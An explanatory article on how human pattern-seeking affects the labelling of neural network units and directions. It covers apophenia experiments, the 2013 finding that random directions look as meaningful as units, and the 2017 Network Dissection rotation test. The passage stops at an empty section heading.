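# Human pattern-seeking when judging neural network units and visualizations

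## Units, directions and the human habit of seeing patterns

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind today's image recognizers and chatbots. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. A training process automatically adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, often billions of them, until the outputs are right, so the finished program comes with no explanation of what its parts do. To study a part, researchers commonly collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, or generate an artificial image that activates it even more strongly, and then look for a common theme.

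People who look for a pattern in a network's units or directions usually find one, such as dog fur, curved edges or sentences about war. This doesn't show that the network learned the pattern, because people also see faces in clouds, and photographs and sentences fall into natural groups whether or not a network has processed them. Since 2013, researchers have run experiments to work out how much of the meaning people see in networks comes from the network, how much from the data and how much from the person looking.

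### Activations and directions

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers for every input. A unit is one position in that list, and the number in that position is the unit's activation. In text networks, a unit is a single neuron. Image networks apply the same detector at every location in the picture, so a unit there is usually a channel, which is all the copies of one detector.

Suppose a layer has only three units, and four photographs produce the following (invented) activations. The last column comes from a calculation explained below.

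| Photo | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score along (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3.8 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5.0 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2.2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |

Photo B gives the list (3, 2, 4). These three numbers are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space, where every other photo has its own point. Real layers have many more units, so their activation spaces have too many dimensions to draw. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, worked in the 768-dimensional space of BERT, a language model from Google.

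A direction is an arrow in this space, which can be written as a list of three numbers. The dot product measures how far a photo lies along a direction by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For photo B and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), it is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. For photo B and the direction (1, 0, 0), it is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 4 × 0 = 3, which is the activation of unit 1. A single unit is therefore also a direction, one that runs along an axis. The two directions rank the photos differently, with photo A highest for unit 1 and photo B highest for (0.6, 0, 0.8).

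You get a random direction by drawing three numbers at random and scaling the arrow to a standard length. Random directions are a natural comparison for single units, because if a network stores its concepts in units, the inputs that rank highest for a unit should look more meaningful than those that rank highest for a random direction. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found no apparent difference, which caused some surprise.

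### How researchers put a name to a unit

To interpret a unit, researchers usually run a dataset through the network, sort the inputs by the unit's activation, and look at the top ten or so, called its top-activating examples. If all ten photos contain wheels, the researcher labels the unit "wheels". The standard for a shared theme can be very loose. In the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, any property common to a set of sentences counted as a pattern, such as having the same length or mentioning a coat of arms.

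Top-activating examples can mislead because some things often appear together in photographs. If a unit detects grass, its top ten images may mostly show cows. Feature visualization is meant to avoid this problem by building an image from scratch. The researcher starts with random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) applied the method to every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

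Without constraints, the procedure produces fine-grained static that the network responds to strongly but that means nothing to a person. Some researchers therefore penalize fine grain, others shift and rotate the image at random between steps so that only robust shapes survive, and others restrict the search to images from a generator that has learned what real photographs look like. The learned generators give the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues concede that it may then be unclear what came from the network and what came from the generator. When a person recognizes a bird in such a picture, the bird may have come from the generator.

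"Feature Visualization" gives an example of a sensible first label that failed. The image optimized for a unit in one of GoogLeNet's middle layers seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. The researchers then optimized several images at once and rewarded them for differing from each other. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. Fur texture now looked like the better description, and real photographs broadly supported it, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. This method can also mislead, because rewarding variety can cause unrelated details, such as eyes, to appear.

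No single name fits some other units. One in a later layer responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Researchers call this polysemanticity. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states the hypothesis as a formula, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ, where x is the list of activations, each f is a direction, each a is a weight, and nearly all the weights are zero for any one input. For example, photo B's activations (3, 2, 4) equal 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) plus 2 × (0, 1, 0), so two weights are enough to describe it. The directions are called dictionary features. Researchers most often learn them by training a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that converts the activations into a much longer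 list of weights, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from those weights. They then interpret a dictionary feature much as they would a unit, by collecting the inputs that give it the highest weight and naming what those inputs have in common.

With thousands of units or features to label, many researchers now automate the work. They may use an AI judge, which is a language model that writes or scores the descriptions in place of a person. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses a simpler substitute, defining the interpretability of a direction as the average similarity between pairs of its most exciting images. This score doesn't explain why the images are similar, and the same question arises for human judgements.

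### Apophenia

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the term *Apophänie* in 1958, in a book on the beginnings of schizophrenia. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* describes the stages in Conrad's account. In the first, trema, the patient feels something like an actor's tension before going on stage, sensing that something is going on but unable to tell what. Apophany often follows, in which a delusional meaning arrives as a revelation, an "aha" experience, and the unbearable tension lifts. The patient can therefore have an overwhelming sense of discovery when there was nothing to discover.

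The English word apophenia has a milder and broader meaning, which is seeing a meaningful pattern in material that has none. According to Slate (2014), the Swiss psychologist Peter Brugger introduced it in 2001, in a chapter for a book on hauntings and poltergeists, and treated it as a general weakness of human thinking. The same article likens it to a false positive in statistics and repeats a common evolutionary explanation, that an animal wastes some effort if it takes every rustle in the grass for a tiger but dies if it ignores a real one, so evolution could have favored a bias towards false alarms.

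Pareidolia is the visual form of apophenia, as when someone sees a face in a cloud or burnt toast. Early descriptions treated it as a symptom of psychosis, but Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) point out in *Seeing Faces in Things* that it is common in healthy adults and in infants, and that rhesus macaques also look longer at objects that happen to resemble faces.

### Letters and faces in pure noise

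Psychologists can measure this habit with a null control, a condition in which the thing people are looking for is absent by construction, such as an image of random noise in a vision experiment. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) asked people to look for the letter S in unstructured white noise in one experiment and for a smile on a face in another. The observers firmly believed that they had seen what they were looking for.

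The experimenters could also look for what in the noise had triggered the reports, using reverse correlation. This method averages the noise images in which a person reported the target and subtracts the average of those in which the same person reported nothing. If the answers were arbitrary, the difference would be featureless. Gosselin and Schyns used the method to produce a picture of the S or the smile that each observer had apparently been matching against the noise.

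In 2012 Smith, Gosselin and Schyns did the same for whole faces, in an experiment that Neuroskeptic's *The Hidden Face Within* describes for general readers. Five volunteers each judged more than 10,000 grids of random black and white squares, after being told that half of the grids hid a face. They reported a face in 44% of the grids. All five were shocked to learn at the debriefing that none had contained a face. The subtraction gave a fairly clear face for two volunteers, a vaguer one for two more, and hardly anything for the fifth.

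Those observers were few and each did a great many trials. By contrast, Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, tested 699 students on a fixed set of 480 noise images made of dark blobs in three sizes. In the first 40 training trials, half the images contained an easily visible face (or, for one group, a letter). The next 40 had fainter targets, and the last 40 had none, though the students did not know this. All 480 images in the main part were also pure noise, yet the students reported a face or letter on 32% to 36% of those trials across experiments. Excluding people who had failed the easy trials or had almost never reported a target raised this to 38% to 41%. Most participants said afterwards that they were convinced some of the images had contained targets.

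The training blocks are as informative as the main result. The students whom the researchers kept in the first face experiment reported faces in 5% to 6% of noise images when the other half of the trials showed real faces. The rate rose to 29% in the training block without real faces and 39% in the main part, although the noise was of the same kind throughout. With no clear faces to compare against, and with encouragement to keep answering "face" about half the time, people accepted weaker evidence of a face.

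The observers were still picking up something in the images, an accidental arrangement of blobs that came closer to a face than most. In the experiment where every image had an oval drawn on it, reverse correlation turned up dark patches roughly where the eyes, nose and mouth would be. Liu, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing Jesus in toast*, used similar noise images with a smaller group, whom they led to believe that half the images held a face. Over 34% of the responses were false reports of faces. As National Geographic reported, subtracting the averages again gave a crude face shape.

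### What raises the rate

The most obvious possible cause is the instruction. Rieth and colleagues told their students, "You should respond with the presence of a face about half the time." Someone who sees nothing may press the "face" key now and then to comply. Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020) tested this in *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* by running the noise task with two groups. They told the first group, of 42, that faces would appear about 50% of the time. They told the second, of 37, to answer yes only if they thought they had actually seen a face, and not to worry if none appeared for several trials. The second group reported fewer faces, but the evidence for a difference was weak, with a Bayes factor of 1.7, meaning the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the wording mattered as if it did not.

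A comparison across laboratories suggests that expectation has a much bigger effect. Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023), in *No common factor for illusory percepts*, showed 82 adults the same images that Liu and colleagues had used, without telling them what share would contain a target, and false reports fell to about 10%. The missing percentage may not explain the whole gap, because Lhotka and colleagues also changed the procedure in other ways, including showing each image for only 150 milliseconds, where Rieth and colleagues had allowed up to 600. Expectation very probably raises the rate of false reports, but how much of the gap it explains is unsettled.

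People can also bring their own expectations. In *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity in Distinct Layers*, a brain-imaging study, participants looked for faint striped patterns that were present on exactly half the trials. They reported stripes with high confidence on 36% of the trials that contained only noise. Afterwards, they estimated on average that 14% of all trials had been pure noise. Cues that led them to expect a particular pattern did not affect these false reports, which may have come from a general belief that a pattern was usually present.

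People also differ widely in how often they see faces. Salge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 16 people in which the share of "face" answers ranged from nearly 8% for one person to more than 50% for another. In their own first group, people who reported more vivid mental imagery tended to see more faces, though this link weakened once the instructions stopped suggesting that faces were there.

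How often people see illusory faces also depends on the image. Hamilton and colleagues built a simple mathematical model which predicts that illusory faces should be most frequent at a middle level of visual complexity, and tests on people and on face-detection software confirmed the peak. An image with too little detail has nothing to make a face out of, while too much detail hides any face-like pattern. Feature visualizations are dense with curves, textures and occasional eyes, so they may well fall in the range where illusory faces are common, though the study did not test any.

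People who label units work under fairly similar conditions. When they ask what a unit responds to, they assume that it responds to something, much as the students assumed that there were faces. They normally get no feedback when a label is wrong. They can also find a false pattern more easily than the students could, because the students were looking only for faces, while a labeller may settle on any object, texture, topic or turn of phrase.

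### Where an apparent meaning can come from

Seeing a pattern in top-activating examples is only partly like seeing one in noise, because the examples are real photographs and sentences that ranked highest among thousands. Ten items from the top of such a ranking often do have something in common. The pattern a person sees may be real, but one still has to ask what caused it.

Interpretability researchers hope that the pattern comes from the trained network, meaning that training shaped the unit to respond to fur and the photos share fur for that reason. They can test this by checking whether the unit also responds to fur in a different collection of photos, and whether it stops responding when only the fur is removed from a photo.

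Structure in the data can give a unit's top examples a convincing theme even if the unit isn't specialized for it. Photo collections contain many dogs and many cars but little in between. Similar inputs tend to land near one another in activation space, so the items furthest along almost any direction, even a random one, may be similar. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the apparent meaning in BERT's neurons to this clustering and to the peculiarities of each dataset. Training also contributes, because it helps determine which sentences BERT places close together. The theme of a list can therefore reflect how the whole network arranges its inputs without being evidence about the particular unit. But some of the resemblance may come from the data regardless of training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) supports this possibility,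 reporting that networks with random weights scored much like trained ones. Feature visualizations can also pick up structure from the data when they are made with a generator trained on real photographs.

The remaining source is the observer. A person may see a theme in ten items that are alike only by coincidence, as the students did with blobs. Perhaps more often, the items share several features and the person names the wrong one, roughly as happened with the dog's head and the fur. Bolukbasi and colleagues list annotator error among their explanations and suspect that some patterns come from an overactive imagination.

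Each null control removes a different possible source of the patterns people report. If people still report patterns in inputs drawn at random, those patterns cannot come from the network's ranking, so they must come from the observer or from a dataset so narrow that any ten items look alike. Using a random direction in the same trained network removes only whatever is special about single units. Using a network with random weights removes the effect of training. Without any of these comparisons, a finding that people saw a clear meaning in, say, 80% of a network's units is little evidence of how much each source contributed.

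## The 2013 finding that random directions look as meaningful as units

In December 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and six co-authors published *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. Most researchers know the paper for adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, recognised the paper in its 2024 Test of Time awards, and the award summary covered only that discovery. But the paper's first experiment tested whether single units are a sensible place to look for meaning.

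Earlier researchers had named units by their top-activating examples. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this assumes units are special among the directions of activation space, and tested the assumption by comparing units with random directions.

### What Szegedy and colleagues did

They began with a pool of images, which they called I. The pool contained only held-out images, which come from the same source as the training images but play no part in training. For each unit they then looked for the image x′ that satisfies

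x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all images x in I.

Here φ(x) is the list of activations that the layer produces for image x. The symbol eᵢ stands for a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and the angle brackets mean the dot product, so the whole expression is the activation of unit i. "Arg max" picks the image for which that number is largest. In practice they looked at a row of images at or near the maximum. For the comparison they replaced eᵢ with v, a list of random numbers of the same length:

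x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, over all images x in I.

In the three-unit example with four invented photographs, photo A has the largest activation along e₁ = (1, 0, 0), and photo B has the largest along v = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

Szegedy and colleagues did this for two networks. The first was a small network they trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used the 10,000 MNIST test images as its pool. The second was AlexNet, which won a major image recognition contest in 2012 by sorting photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. For each network, they printed four rows of images for single units and four for random directions, and labeled every row.

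| Network | Labels for single units | Labels for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | lower round stroke; upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke; left, upper round stroke; diagonal straight stroke | upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke; lower left loop; round top stroke; right, upper round stroke |
| AlexNet | white flowers; postures; round, spiky flowers; round green or yellow objects | white, spread flowers; white dogs; spread shapes; dogs with brown heads |

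A reader could hardly tell if someone swapped the two columns. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that random directions are "semantically indistinguishable" from units, and that the activation space as a whole, rather than the individual units, holds most of the information about meaning. This challenged the idea that networks disentangle their inputs, giving separate properties such as shape, colour and pose a unit each. They saw a parallel in then-recent work on word vectors, which represents words as points in a space and relationships as directions between them. For instance, the direction from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the direction from "king" to "queen".

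### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is sixteen rows of pictures, which Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye and labeled themselves. They don't report how many units and directions they looked at, or how many had a clear theme. They had no independent raters, and nobody judged the rows without knowing which ones came from units. They also showed no rows of randomly chosen images as a control.

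It is also unclear how they picked the sixteen rows. They describe one set of adversarial images in the same paper as "strictly randomly chosen", but don't say this about the rows for units and directions.

Even if the examples had been chosen at random, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Suppose that nearly every unit gives a clear row, but only 80% of random directions do. All eight random directions would still look clear about 0.8⁸ = 17% of the time, and the two columns of the table would look alike. *Feature Visualization* reports that, in its authors' experience with image networks, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. That isn't strong evidence either, because Olah and colleagues give no figures and hand-picked the random directions they displayed for being interpretable.

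Another weakness is that Szegedy and colleagues wrote the labels after seeing the images and didn't test them on new ones. Three of the sixteen labels contain an "or", two for units and one for a random direction. One MNIST unit is labelled "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". Handwritten 0, 2, 3, 8 and 9 curve at the top, and 1, 4 and 7 usually end in a straight stroke, so the label fits at least eight of the ten digits and almost any row of them. The unit may respond to both kinds of stroke, as a polysemantic unit would, but a person who started with "upper round stroke" and then saw a few digits that didn't fit could have ended up with the same label.

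In 2014, Carnegie Mellon statistician Cosma Shalizi raised the problem of the missing comparison in slides for a reading group, later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. Shalizi remarked that people are very good at finding properties that link random objects, and asked how much meaning they would read into a random collection of images of the same size. The objection applies both to the older claim that units have meanings and to the 2013 critique of it, since both rely on a person finding a theme in a row of images.

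Shalizi's evidence was an experiment by Zhu, Rogers and Gibson, in *Human Rademacher Complexity* (2009). Rademacher complexity is a measure from learning theory of how easily a learner can fit random noise, and Zhu and colleagues measured it in 80 undergraduates. Each student received a sheet of 5, 10, 20 or 40 items, either English words or computer-drawn shapes, and each item carried a label, A or B, that the researchers had assigned at random. The students did not know this. They had three minutes to study the sheet, then did ten sums to clear their short-term memory, and then labelled the same items again without the answers. The score for one student is

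|(2/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)|,

where n is the number of items, σᵢ is the random label of item i written as +1 or −1, f(xᵢ) is the student's answer written the same way, and Σ means adding up over all items. A student who reproduces every label scores 2, and one whose answers have nothing to do with the labels scores close to 0.

With five items, nine out of ten students in both the word and shape groups offered a rule for the random labels. One thought the categories depended on whether a word contained the letter T, and another on whether a shape "faces" downward. With 40 items, about half the students said they believed the labels were random. At every number of items except five, students found random labels easier to explain for words than for shapes, presumably because they knew more about words and so could try more rules, including "relates to motel service".

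A follow-up used real rules, which is closer to what a labeller does. Five students each saw five words sorted by whether they had five letters or fewer. All five students reproduced the labels perfectly, but the explanations they had found didn't generalize. On 100 new words, their error rates ranged from 26% to 69% and averaged 51%, about what guessing would give.

Sorting items into two groups is probably harder than naming the theme of a row of images, since a theme only has to fit the images in the row and doesn't have to exclude any others. The rows in the 2013 paper were also short, so some of the sixteen labels may well be spurious, but we can't tell how many without a row of random images for comparison.

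### Why a random direction can give a coherent row

Still, most of the themes observers saw were probably real. Eight photographs of white dogs do have something in common. A random direction can rank similar images highest because images form clusters in activation space, and the top of a ranking tends to fall inside one cluster.

Suppose the pool contains 10,000 images in ten clusters of 1,000, roughly like the ten digits in the MNIST test set. Each image's score along a random direction is a sum over many units with random weights, so the centres of the ten clusters fall much like ten random draws from a bell curve. We can scale the scores so that this curve has a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 1. Images within a cluster resemble one another, so we assume their scores spread around the cluster's centre with a standard deviation of only 0.3.

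If you draw ten numbers from such a curve, the largest is 1.54 on average and the second largest is 1.00. The expected gap between the two highest centres is therefore about 0.54, or 1.8 times the spread within a cluster.

When the centres sit at these average positions, the top nine images almost certainly all come from the leading cluster. The best nine of that cluster's 1,000 images lie at least 2.4 within-cluster standard deviations above its centre, so they score about 1.54 + 2.4 × 0.3 = 2.26 or more. An image from the runner-up cluster, whose centre is at 1.00, would have to lie about 4.2 standard deviations above that centre to reach the same score. In a bell curve, only about one image in 70,000 does, so the chance that any of the runner-up's 1,000 images gets into the top nine is only about 1 in 70.

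In about one in five random directions, the two highest centres are less than 0.15 apart, and the second-highest cluster usually supplies two or more of the nine images. An accurate label for these directions would need an "or". Averaged over all random directions, roughly eight of the nine images still come from a single cluster.

The example doesn't depend much on the clusters being tight. With the centres at their average positions, about seven of the top nine images would still come from the leading cluster even if images varied as much within a cluster as the centres vary among themselves, with both standard deviations at 1. Bell curves thin out very quickly far from the middle, so a cluster with a slightly higher average has many more of the extreme images, and those are the top-activating examples.

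An observer who sees nine white dogs and writes "white dogs" has described the row correctly, but that label doesn't describe the direction. The direction orders all ten clusters, and the row shows only the first. In the example, a typical image from the second cluster scores higher than more than four-fifths of the whole pool, yet no image from that cluster appears in the row.

If the argument is right, themes should also repeat across random directions. Ten clusters can supply only ten pure themes, so a thousand random directions would keep showing the same few. Real collections have many more clusters, of very different sizes, but some repetition should remain. The AlexNet labels do show a little. White flowers appear at the top of both a unit and a random direction. Two of the four random directions gave dogs, and about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds. Eight rows are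 too few to prove anything, but counting themes over several hundred directions would have been an easy test.

The same calculation applies to units, because a unit is also a direction. Unless training has lined the clusters up with the axes, a unit's top images will come mostly from one cluster. A unit that isn't specialized for anything should therefore still produce a coherent row of images.

The example with ten bell curves is simpler than real activations, so it shows only that the effect is possible. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* gives some evidence that clusters matter in practice. In that study, activations from an early layer of ResNet50, another image classifier, were grouped with a standard clustering algorithm, and the centre of each group was used as a direction. The top five images along these directions were more alike,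 by an automatic similarity score, than the top five for single units. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a related effect in the language model BERT. It has since become standard to warn that a description based on top-activating examples can reflect regularities in the examples even when the direction is random, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists this among the known illusions of interpretability.

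### Two readings of the result

Szegedy and colleagues inferred from their result that meaning is spread through the whole space. Shalizi concluded that the network has no "white flower" cell, because it represents white flowers across many units, and called this a vindication of the "parallel distributed processing" school of neural network research. More recently, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cited the 2013 result among the observations that began the modern discussion of units with several meanings.

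The superposition hypothesis predicts that only certain directions will be meaningful, and a random direction is very unlikely to be one of them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost every direction you could name in advance, so it would pick up a faint mixture of many concepts. Random directions should therefore look worse than the concept directions. They might look as good as units, but only because units would be mixtures too. In 2013, the rows for both units and random directions looked clean anyway, probably because looking only at the top of the ranking hides the mixture.

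The other reading is that a person who looks at the top few images will find a theme for practically any direction, whether or not the network uses that direction.

The experiment can support a modest form of this second reading. Szegedy and colleagues changed only the direction and saw no difference in the rows of images. So in these two networks, looking at the top images did not distinguish units from arbitrary directions, and a row with a clear theme is poor evidence that a unit is special. This holds whether the themes came from clusters, from the network or from the observers' imagination.

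Szegedy and colleagues did not test random directions in the same network before training or in the raw pixels. To support the claim that the space carries the meaning, they needed a comparison like these, where the space should carry less of it. If random directions there gave muddled rows, the meaning in the trained network's rows would have come from training, but if they also gave clear rows, much of it would have come from the photographs.

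The two readings can both be partly true. Training may well pull photographs of dogs closer together. If so, the space holds information about dogs, and random directions pick it up. But that information lies in how the points are arranged, so it doesn't make every direction a concept.

The experiment also can't show that units are no more meaningful than random directions, because a method that finds a theme almost everywhere would miss a real advantage of units. Detecting such an advantage takes a stricter criterion, fixed before anyone looks at the images. *Network Dissection* (2017) used one to compare units with randomly rotated directions.

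## The 2017 rotation test: units against random directions under a fixed criterion

In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and three colleagues repeated the 2013 comparison without asking anyone to describe rows of pictures. Their method checks each unit against a fixed list of concepts that people had already marked in photographs. A formula decides whether the unit matches one of them, so nobody can stretch a description to fit the pictures. The method can also score every unit in a layer, whereas the 2013 paper showed four per network.

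### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Bau and colleagues first merged five labelled image collections into one, called Broden, with about 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts are scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and eleven colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

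They then ran every image through the network and recorded each unit's activation at every position. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. The unit's active region in an image is the set of positions above the threshold, scaled up to the size of the image.

Next they compared the active region with the pixels labelled as a given concept, using a score called intersection over union:

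IoU = (pixels in both the active region and the concept) / (pixels in at least one of them).

Both counts add up pixels over all images that have labels of the same type as the concept. Suppose a unit's active region covers 1,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 1,500, and 200 pixels belong to both. The score is 200 / (1,000 + 1,500 − 200), or about 0.087. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its score for some concept exceeded 0.04. If several concepts qualified, they kept the one with the highest score. They rated a layer by the number of different concepts its units detected, which they called the number of unique detectors.

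The overlap score penalizes labels that are too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary unit that responds only to pets (dogs and cats). "Dog" is too narrow because it leaves out cats, and "animal" is too broad because it includes horses. Only "pet" gets a perfect score of 1.

A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient in one sense. If the active region and the concept are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their area, so most of a "lamp detector's" strongest activations can fall on things other than lamps. But two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score only about 0.0025 by chance, one-sixteenth of the cut-off.

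### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first was that most directions in activation space match a concept, so units have no special status. They treated this as the default because of the 2013 result. The second was that such matches are unusual, and that units match concepts because training aligns concepts with units.

To decide between them, they replaced a layer's axes with randomly chosen ones. This changes how the network's information is divided among the axes but loses none of it. In the three-unit example, Photo B had activations (3, 2, 4). If we replace the three axes with (0.6, 0, 0.8), (0, 1, 0) and (−0.8, 0, 0.6), which are still perpendicular and of length 1, Photo B's scores along them are 5, 2 and 0. Multiplying each score by its axis and adding the results gives back the original activations.

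The test used the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to classify photographs of 205 kinds of places, such as kitchens and coasts. The layer has 256 units. If f(x) is the list of their activations for image x, the rotated list is Qf(x), where Q is a random orthogonal matrix, which turns the whole space without stretching it. The rest of the network, g, turns f(x) into an answer. A modified version, g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), undoes the rotation first and gives the same answer, so the rotated network is just as accurate. If concepts lay along most directions, it should also have about as many unique detectors as the original.

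The fully rotated representation had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original units. Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes in small steps, using a fractional power Q^α that leaves the units unchanged at α = 0 and applies the full rotation at α = 1. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation increased. The fifth that remained after full rotation fits the 2013 impression that some random directions have a clear meaning.

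In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer journal version, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the places network, which had started with more. They also retrained the top layers of a places network on either the original or the rotated activations. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with the rotated ones, so the network could learn the task about equally well from either.

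The 80% figure counts different concepts, not the units that match a concept. If random directions keep picking out the same few clusters of photographs, the number of different concepts falls even if just as many directions match something. For the rotated axes, the 2017 papers do not separate this repetition from a drop in the number of matching directions. A later rotation test on another network, described below, measured the fraction of interpretable units and also found a drop.

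### Whether people accept the labels

In both versions of the paper, paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked the labels. The check used descriptions from an earlier study, in which three people per unit looked at the image patches that activated it most and each wrote a short phrase. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the one given with the most confidence if all three disagreed. Raters then judged whether the phrase was valid, and units whose phrases passed counted as interpretable.

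For those units, raters saw a phrase and fifteen images with the active patches highlighted, and said whether the phrase described most of the patches. The phrase was either the human one or the Network Dissection label, and the raters did not know which.

| Layer of AlexNet | Interpretable units | Raters accepted the human phrase | Raters accepted the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
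| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did best in the fifth layer, where the rotation test took place. According to Zhou and colleagues, raters there accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units but only 39% for texture units, compared with 90% and 96% of the human phrases. In some disagreements, both descriptions of the pictures were reasonable. For example, people called one unit "horizontal lines" that the algorithm labelled "crosswalk", and another "windows" that it labelled "chequered".

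This is decent evidence that the labels in the fifth layer mean something to people. People found a valid phrase for 194 of the 256 units in that layer, or 76%, but nobody rated random directions, so we cannot tell how much of that figure reflects a human readiness to find themes.

### Why the result differs from 2013

The 2013 labellers looked at the few images with the highest activations and could use any words they liked. Network Dissection has a fixed vocabulary and uses far more activations, the top 0.5% across the Broden dataset. That is about 50,000 positions for AlexNet's fifth layer, which divides each image into a 13 by 13 grid. Searching 1,197 concepts for the best match gives the algorithm many chances to find one, but the search is the same for units and rotated axes.

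Judging a direction by its top pictures, as in 2013, can give a different result from measuring its overlap with labels. In an example from the journal version, Zhou and colleagues searched the units, and then the rotated axes, for the best detector of each of five concepts. For most of the five, the unit had both the higher score and the more convincing pictures. For "head", the top pictures along the rotated axis looked highly consistent, but the axis overlapped less with labelled heads across the whole dataset than the unit did.

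In *Feature Visualization*, published later in 2017, Olah and colleagues wrote that random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than units, which broadly agreed with both results. They also said they had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions, or whether any directions are particularly meaningful.

### Objections to the criterion

Network Dissection can only find concepts that somebody has labelled. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room, a concept with no entry in Broden. A unit that responds to the legs of wooden stools would also score badly, because it would cover so little of the area labelled "chair". These gaps lower the count for units and random directions alike, so they can explain the 80% drop only if random directions carry unlabelled concepts more often than units do. That is possible, since one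 of the 2013 labels for a random direction was "spread shapes", which does not look like a dictionary entry. The rotation test shows only that AlexNet's units match common English words for visible things more often than random directions do.

A unit's label also depends on the threshold. Zhou and colleagues describe one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. When they loosened the threshold so that the active regions grew, the best label for both became "brown". Large concepts can only score well against large regions. At the standard 0.5% threshold, a concept that covers an eighth of all pixels cannot score above 0.04, even if it contains the whole active region. Zhou and colleagues found that changing the 0.04 cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They don't report whether the 80% drop holds at other cut-offs.

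*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) objected to the word "detector". The paper examined a few units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in two other image classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. It measured how many images of the object activated the unit above a threshold (the hit rate) and how many other images did so (the false-alarm rate). The hit rates were poor and the false-alarm rates high, as you would expect when two equal regions can pass Network Dissection's cut-off by sharing 8% of their area. This is a good reason not to say that a unit "detects lamps". It weakens the rotation test less, because that test compares how well units and random directions match concepts, and both are held to the same cut-off.

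A match can also be accurate without showing what the unit responds to in general. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on places, one unit began as a detector of white dogs. Its best label changed to "white" and "crystalline", then settled on "waterfall". The unit may have responded to some pale, broken texture all along, and its label may have depended on which pale things the network was seeing. The label also describes only the unit's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest range of a neuron's activations accounts for only a very small part of its effect on the network, and that the inputs that produce weaker activations are often very different.

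There is good evidence, though, that the labels depend on training as well as on the photographs in Broden. When Zhou and colleagues dissected a network trained to colour in black-and-white pictures, they found almost no colour units, which makes sense because the network had never received a coloured input. In the AlexNet trained on places, detectors for objects and parts only began to appear after about 10,000 training steps.

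### Networks whose units are not special

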